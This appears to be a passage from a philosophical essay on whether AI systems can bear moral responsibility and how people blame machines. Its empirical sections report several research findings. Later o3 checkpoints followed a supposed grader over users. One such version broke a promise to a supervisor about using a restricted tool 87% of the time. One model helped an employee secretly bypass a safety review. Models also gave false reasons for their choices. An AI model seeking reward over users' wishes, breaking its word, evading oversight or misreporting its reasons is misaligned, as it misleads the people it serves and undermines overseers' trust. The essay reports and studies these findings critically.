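Champagne says little about which property machines lack. He observes that *Star Trek* treats the alien Worf as a moral agent without any argument, but spends a whole episode establishing the android Data's standing. He infers that we intuitively favour flesh, and says that flesh matters even if we do not yet fully know why. But viewers can see that Worf is proud and quick to anger, while Data is supposed to have no emotions, so they may be treating flesh as a sign of feeling. In that case, a machine with feelings would be as good a candidate for moral agency as an alien.

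Oimann and Tollon sort seven authors by whether they base responsibility on capacities such as control or on our practices. They put Tigard in the second group, the process view, with Coeckelbergh, and find that nobody in it believes in responsibility gaps. That placement fits Tigard's reply to Champagne better than it fits the paper that started the exchange, where he refused to choose between the two views. They also recommend McKenna's theory, on which being responsible and holding responsible depend on each other and neither comes first. That may describe Tigard best, since he says he finds a combination plausible and elsewhere uses McKenna's idea of responsibility as a conversation.

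Readers disagree about what Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) implies for machines. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, takes Tigard to argue that if we can trace a harm to people, they are responsible, and if there is no fitting target at all, the demand for one was misplaced, so there is no gap either way. Danaher adds that Tigard allows some kinds of responsibility to some machines, whereas de Ruiter reads him as exempting AI from the reactive attitudes. Both readings fit a sentence from the paper, quoted in *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025), where Tigard writes that we can repair a mismatch in accountability through "retrospective measures toward human associates" or by "adopting forward-looking aims in our interactions with technology". So designers, programmers or users answer for what has happened, while our dealings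 with the machine aim at better behaviour in future. We would then correct the machine without resenting it, which counts as holding it responsible if correction is enough, as *Artificial Moral Responsibility* suggests it can be.

### Robots that follow the rules

*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) starts from the same practices but reaches a bolder conclusion. It argues that a robot that could reliably follow the moral rules of its surroundings would be a morally responsible agent, and so a member of the moral community.

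Gogoshin's argument begins with what blame accomplishes. Suppose a man has promised to help a friend move house, but stays at a sports bar to see the end of a match. The friend finds out and resents him. The resentment stings, which gives the man a further reason to behave better next time, but it does not teach him that he should keep his promises, because he already knew that. Gogoshin concludes that blame and praise directly shape only behaviour, much as parents train small children with sanctions and rewards.

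Gogoshin adds that we cannot see one another's motives and rarely ask people why they did the right thing. A man who helps only to impress bystanders gets the same approval as one who cares. She reasons that an agent needs only the capacity for reliably good behaviour to count as responsible under our practices, because those practices neither reliably detect nor directly produce anything more. Humans acquire this capacity because disapproval hurts, but a robot might be designed with it. She leaves it to others to say whether engineers can build such a robot.

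If the hospital's program for ranking patients reliably followed every moral rule that applied to its role, it would meet Gogoshin's threshold for responsibility. Tigard would ask separately whether the program could answer for a ranking, whether it could register the staff's disapproval, and whether the ranking expressed a character, and his answers might differ. Gogoshin herself draws this contrast, saying that on the view Tigard adopts, agents with particular deficits would have a restricted status in the moral community.

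Gogoshin's argument is weakest where it infers what we are responding to from what we can observe. A doctor may observe only a fever and a rash, but she diagnoses an infection. Likewise, you see only the stranger's foot coming down, but you resent his contempt, and you stop resenting him when you learn that the train lurched. Gogoshin accepts that we look harder at motives after wrongdoing, though she thinks we often judge them superficially. If so, we are judging motives badly, which is different from judging only behaviour.

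Her standard also has the odd result that some of the worst offenders would not be responsible for what they do. She holds that adults who consistently break moral rules lack the capacity to follow them reliably, although others treat them as responsible.

Gogoshin concedes that it might never be appropriate to blame a robot, which could not feel guilt or be forgiven. She replies with philosopher Angela Smith's distinction between being blameworthy and being someone others should actively blame. That distinction works well for a person already full of remorse, whom it might be cruel to reproach further. It is harder to apply to an agent that nobody could ever appropriately blame. To call such a robot responsible, Gogoshin has to rely on what it can do, regardless of how others should respond to it. Although she starts from our practices, her position is very close to a property view in which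 the property is reliable good behaviour.

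## Do people blame machines, and can machines respond to blame?

Tigard makes two empirical predictions, that people's moral responses will adapt to AI systems and that machines will learn from our anger and praise. If people could not take a machine seriously enough to blame it, or if blame changed nothing in the machine, there would be little point in extending blame to machines.

### Someone or something?

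For *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, Adrienne de Ruiter (2026) interviewed eleven people who had a close tie to an AI companion. Six used the companion app Replika and five OpenAI's ChatGPT. Eight were in a romantic relationship with the companion and three considered it a friend. She interviewed each person twice in 2025, three to eight weeks apart, and asked about reactive attitudes such as resentment and guilt.

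De Ruiter's participants alternated between treating the companion as someone and as something. A woman she calls Sabrina did not hold it against her companion when it forgot things, because OpenAI had made it forget between conversations. She was harder on her husband when he forgot things, because it suggested that he hadn't paid attention. De Ruiter points out that Sabrina was not really forgiving the companion, because she did not think it had done anything wrong. Another woman, Georgia, got angry when her companion told her untrue things. She then reminded herself what its makers had built it to do, and decided that her anger was partly her own fault for forgetting this.

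Chloe reacted differently. When her companion said something hurtful, she could have pressed "retry" to get another reply, but she asked it whether it really saw her that way. She said she could never press the button because she felt she was speaking with someone. She was quarrelling with it, which Strawson's objective attitude rules out.

Some participants also felt guilty about how they treated the companion. Lisa, a student, felt bad about ordering ChatGPT to summarise an article without thanking it, though she told herself that it wouldn't mind. But participants rarely said they were grateful to their companions. One said of a moment when her companion had been pushing for something she didn't like, "You're here to make me happy".

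De Ruiter's study of eleven people shows that such responses occur, and that knowing how the software works does not always prevent them. As she acknowledges, it cannot show how common the responses are. She recruited mainly through online groups for people with AI companions and looked for people who considered the relationship important, which would have excluded anyone who tried a companion briefly and did not take it seriously. Some participants joined because they wanted to share good experiences.

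The interviews fit Tigard's expectation that our attitudes can extend to machines. But Sabrina and Georgia cared about what the companion was. They stopped resenting it and excused it as soon as they thought about how it was made, as Champagne would predict.

### Earlier experiments on blame

In an earlier and larger study, *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) analysed answers from 513 people in the United States who had each read a story about "Jarvis" spreading a fertilizer that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions. Jarvis either knew about the pollution or didn't, and people either fell ill or were spared because heavy rain diluted the fertilizer.

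Participants' judgments depended far more on what Jarvis knew than on whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot. They thought it about equally wrong for each of the three to pollute knowingly. They were as willing to say that the robot "knew" as that the man did, even when they could choose a more cautious phrase, such as "had information". In most versions of the story, they blamed the robot somewhat less than the man.

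Oddly, participants blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did. The effect was small, and only just statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution. Stuart and Kneer favour the explanation that people look for a human who is really responsible when someone gets hurt, but can blame a robot freely when little is at stake.

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, ran two experiments with 200 people each, using real bail cases from Florida. An AI system or a person advised on whether to grant bail in one experiment, and made the decision in the other. Participants blamed the AI about as much as the human, and expected both to justify what they did. But they were less inclined to say that protecting the defendant's rights was the AI's duty or task. This is strange, because we normally blame people for failing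 in their duties. Perhaps some participants used "blame" to mean little more than "cause", as when someone blames the weather for a late train.

Two years later, in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) reported three more studies with 1,153 people in all. They asked how much blame should go to an AI system, its designers and its users. When the system gave a plainly discriminatory reason for its decision, such as someone's race, participants blamed the designers and users more, but did not blame the machine more. How unfair or harmful the decision seemed made little or no difference to how much they blamed the machine. That depended on whether they thought blaming a machine made sense at all, and those who did blamed it as much as they blamed the designers and users.

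This last finding suggests that attitudes could change considerably if more people came to accept the idea, as Tigard hopes. But it shows only a correlation. An attempt to change how autonomous the machine seemed had failed, so the finding rests partly on participants' written explanations. It is also awkward for Tigard, because resentment is supposed to depend on how badly someone has treated us, and these participants' blame of machines hardly depended on that.

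All these participants judged imaginary machines. De Ruiter's participants had interacted with real ones, but the problems were hurt feelings and forgotten conversations. None of this work shows how people would respond to a real machine that had seriously injured them.

### What does a machine learn from approval?

Developers now routinely train AI models on human approval. In a common method, people compare two of a model's answers and choose the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices and then scores new answers. The training software adjusts the first model's numerical weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. For tasks such as coding, an automatic test can provide the score instead. Researchers call whatever assigns the score the grader.

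Tigard was right that praise and criticism can shape a machine, but most of that shaping happens before anyone uses it. If you shout at a chatbot, it may apologise and do better for the rest of the conversation. Some chatbots also keep notes about their users, so the effect may last into later conversations. But your anger will not usually change the model itself unless the company later trains on what you said.

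It is also unclear what the model learns. A model that tries to do what its users want and one that tries to get a high score behave identically as long as the grader rewards what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They took versions of OpenAI's model o3 from different stages of one training run. They trained two copies of a version, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. One copy read that the grader rewarded a certain style of code while users, or OpenAI's leaders, preferred another. The other copy read the reverse. If each copy then wrote code in the style its grader supposedly rewarded, the model was following the grader and not the people.

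The later versions did this more than the earlier ones. In one transcript, a user asked a late version for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model answered 4.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. They report in the full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), that a late version broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents said the grader rewarded finishing the task, but 9% when they said the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively.

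If we only want sanctions to change behaviour, this is encouraging, because the late version usually kept its word when it believed honesty would be rewarded. But it had not learned that promises matter. A child who stops hitting her brother only while her parents are watching has learned to avoid being scolded, but not that hitting is wrong. The model's good conduct could similarly disappear once it believed nobody was grading it. Cogley's "machine guilt" required a robot to represent its action as wrong, but these versions of o3 seem to have become better at representing what would score badly.

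The experiment does not show what a model would learn from careful moral criticism, because the versions had no safety training and were rewarded for success at tasks, not moral conduct. Children also start by avoiding punishment, and many come to care about the people they might hurt. Still, in this training run, more reward made the model more sensitive to the grader. Højmark and colleagues also expect the tendency to be hard to train away, because a model that seeks reward can respond to a correction just by updating its beliefs about what the grader wants.

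Ordinary human anger might be an especially poor way to teach machines. Stuart and Kneer warn that if people blame robots less when harm occurs, a robot trained on blame could learn to take riskier actions. The 2023 experiments add to the worry because people's blame did not depend on how fairly the machine acted, so a machine could not learn fairness from it.

### Are the reasons it gives the real ones?

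Tigard's other main practice, demanding reasons, works only if the machine's answers are connected to why it acted. Champagne doubted that they would be. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of language models' behaviour by changing the prompt and seeing whether the behaviour changed. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a short computer function whose inputs were called "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake only once in 30 attempts. It had apparently relied on the names without working through the arithmetic.

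Another of their cases is closer to the ones Tigard has in mind. A model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the experiments suggested that it did so because of a line in its instructions telling it to be "direct, honest, and bold". An employer who asked the model why would need to hear about that line, and would then want to talk to whoever wrote it. But Karvonen and colleagues found that the causes of many behaviours were hard to predict even from the reasoning that models wrote out before answering.

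The reasons models give for their choices are sometimes false. In *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, Rastogi (2026) asked small models to choose among several answers to a question and to say what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the text. A false reason can still affect a choice, as when you avoid a restaurant because you wrongly believe it is closed. To test whether the stated reasons affected the models' choices, Rastogi took cases where the fact really was missing, added it, and asked again. In one of three runs, this changed the choices more than adding an irrelevant sentence did, but the other two runs did not confirm the result.

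Tigard can point to signs of improvement. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that larger models are better at identifying changes to a text that would change their own answers. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a change to the prompt would alter their behaviour, and the models improved even on unfamiliar kinds of cases. Training them to explain themselves in their own words had mixed results. For now, people who demand reasons from a commercial model have little evidence for judging whether those reasons are accurate. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of tests of whether its models' written reasoning reflects how they reach their answers.

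### Blame with nobody to receive it

Even a machine that learned the right lessons and gave its true reasons would have nothing to lose when we blamed it. In *Find the Gap*, Vallor and Vierkant (2024) think this matters more than the lack of control that worried Matthias. They agree with Tigard that people, too, often lack control over what they do and misunderstand why they did it. In their view, blame is justified because over time it makes us better at taking one another into account, which it can do because we are vulnerable to each other. If you let a friend down, her anger may shame you, and you might lose her. The machine parts of an AI system can't feel such things or recognise them in others.

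The people behind a machine can respond to blame, but they are often too far from the person who was harmed. Vallor and Vierkant imagine a doctor who misses a diagnosis and leaves her patient permanently disabled. She may never know why she got it wrong, but she and the patient both know that she has to answer for it. If an AI system makes the same error, and a medical professional on a large team only checks samples of its results, the patient has no idea whom to confront, and nobody on the team has a clear duty to face him. But if one doctor had invented and built the system and was its only user, she would clearly have to answer for the error, however little she understood about it.

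The machine is equally invulnerable whether a team or a single doctor runs it. So the example suggests that much of the problem lies in how organisations divide work, and that a hospital could reduce it by making a particular doctor answerable to each patient. Vallor and Vierkant expect solutions to resemble those for large institutions. This is a good argument for finding the right human to hold responsible, but not for blaming the machine.

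The philosopher Dina Babushkina objects more directly that a robot cannot receive blame. When you tell a friend that she hurt you, she can accept the charge, dispute it or feel sorry. A robot can produce the words for any of these responses without receiving the blame. De Ruiter makes a similar point about AI companions. They may apologise for a hurtful comment but apparently cannot feel bad about it, so a person who resents the comment cannot get the remorse they want.

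Tigard has a reply to Vallor and Vierkant, because he doesn't think blame has to hurt. In a passage they quote, he says that we often hold others to account because we want to see "that the future is better than the past". He could say that if engineers can improve a machine without making it ashamed, then shame was only a means to that end. Vallor and Vierkant answer that blaming one another also builds trust and shapes who we are, and that we would lose this even if machines behaved perfectly. That is a reason not to let machines replace people in these exchanges, but it doesn't show that correcting a machine is pointless.

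Tigard could reply to Babushkina that a device receives a complaint, in the modest sense his account of answerability requires, if it recognises the complaint and responds to it. But nobody holds a suggestion box responsible, even though it also receives complaints.

### Do machines shield people?

Lima and colleagues describe a further worry, that AI systems will become "responsibility shields" and take blame that should go to humans. Their own results are fairly reassuring, because participants blamed designers and users heavily. Stuart and Kneer's preferred explanation of their odd result also implies that people turn to blaming humans when the harm is real. However, Lima and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people blamed a machine's users less when the machine explained its mistake. This is awkward for Tigard, who wants machines to explain themselves.

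People can also blame someone who doesn't deserve it. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger whom an automated system has rebooked. The agent didn't cause the problem and can't fix it, but she is the only person there to be angry with. Stedtler and Leventi (2025), in *Who is responsible?*, worry about robots and voice assistants that designers present as female. If these apologise sweetly for every error, they argue, people may come to expect the same of women and blame them more when they don't comply. They describe this as a risk that needs research.

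Lawmakers have begun to stop defendants from shifting blame to AI. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, covers lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. It bars defendants who developed, modified or used the system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it, so the law does not settle Matthias's question of who is at fault when nobody could have predicted what a machine would do.

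In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) propose that courts should sometimes be able to act against the machine itself. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, there may be nobody to sue. They compare it to a ship, which a court can seize and sell when its owners are abroad or hiding behind shell companies, even though nobody thinks the ship is conscious. A limited form of legal personhood would similarly allow a court to seize an AI agent's money or shut down its software.

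Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists on 30 October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). The risk is greatest where a company could set up an AI agent with little money of its own and leave victims to sue it. It is much smaller where the agent has no owner left and victims could recover money only from the agent's own funds.

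Tigard also prefers to hold a person responsible when one can be found. He points out that we already hold dog owners accountable when their dogs bite, although the owners did not choose the bite and may not have foreseen it.
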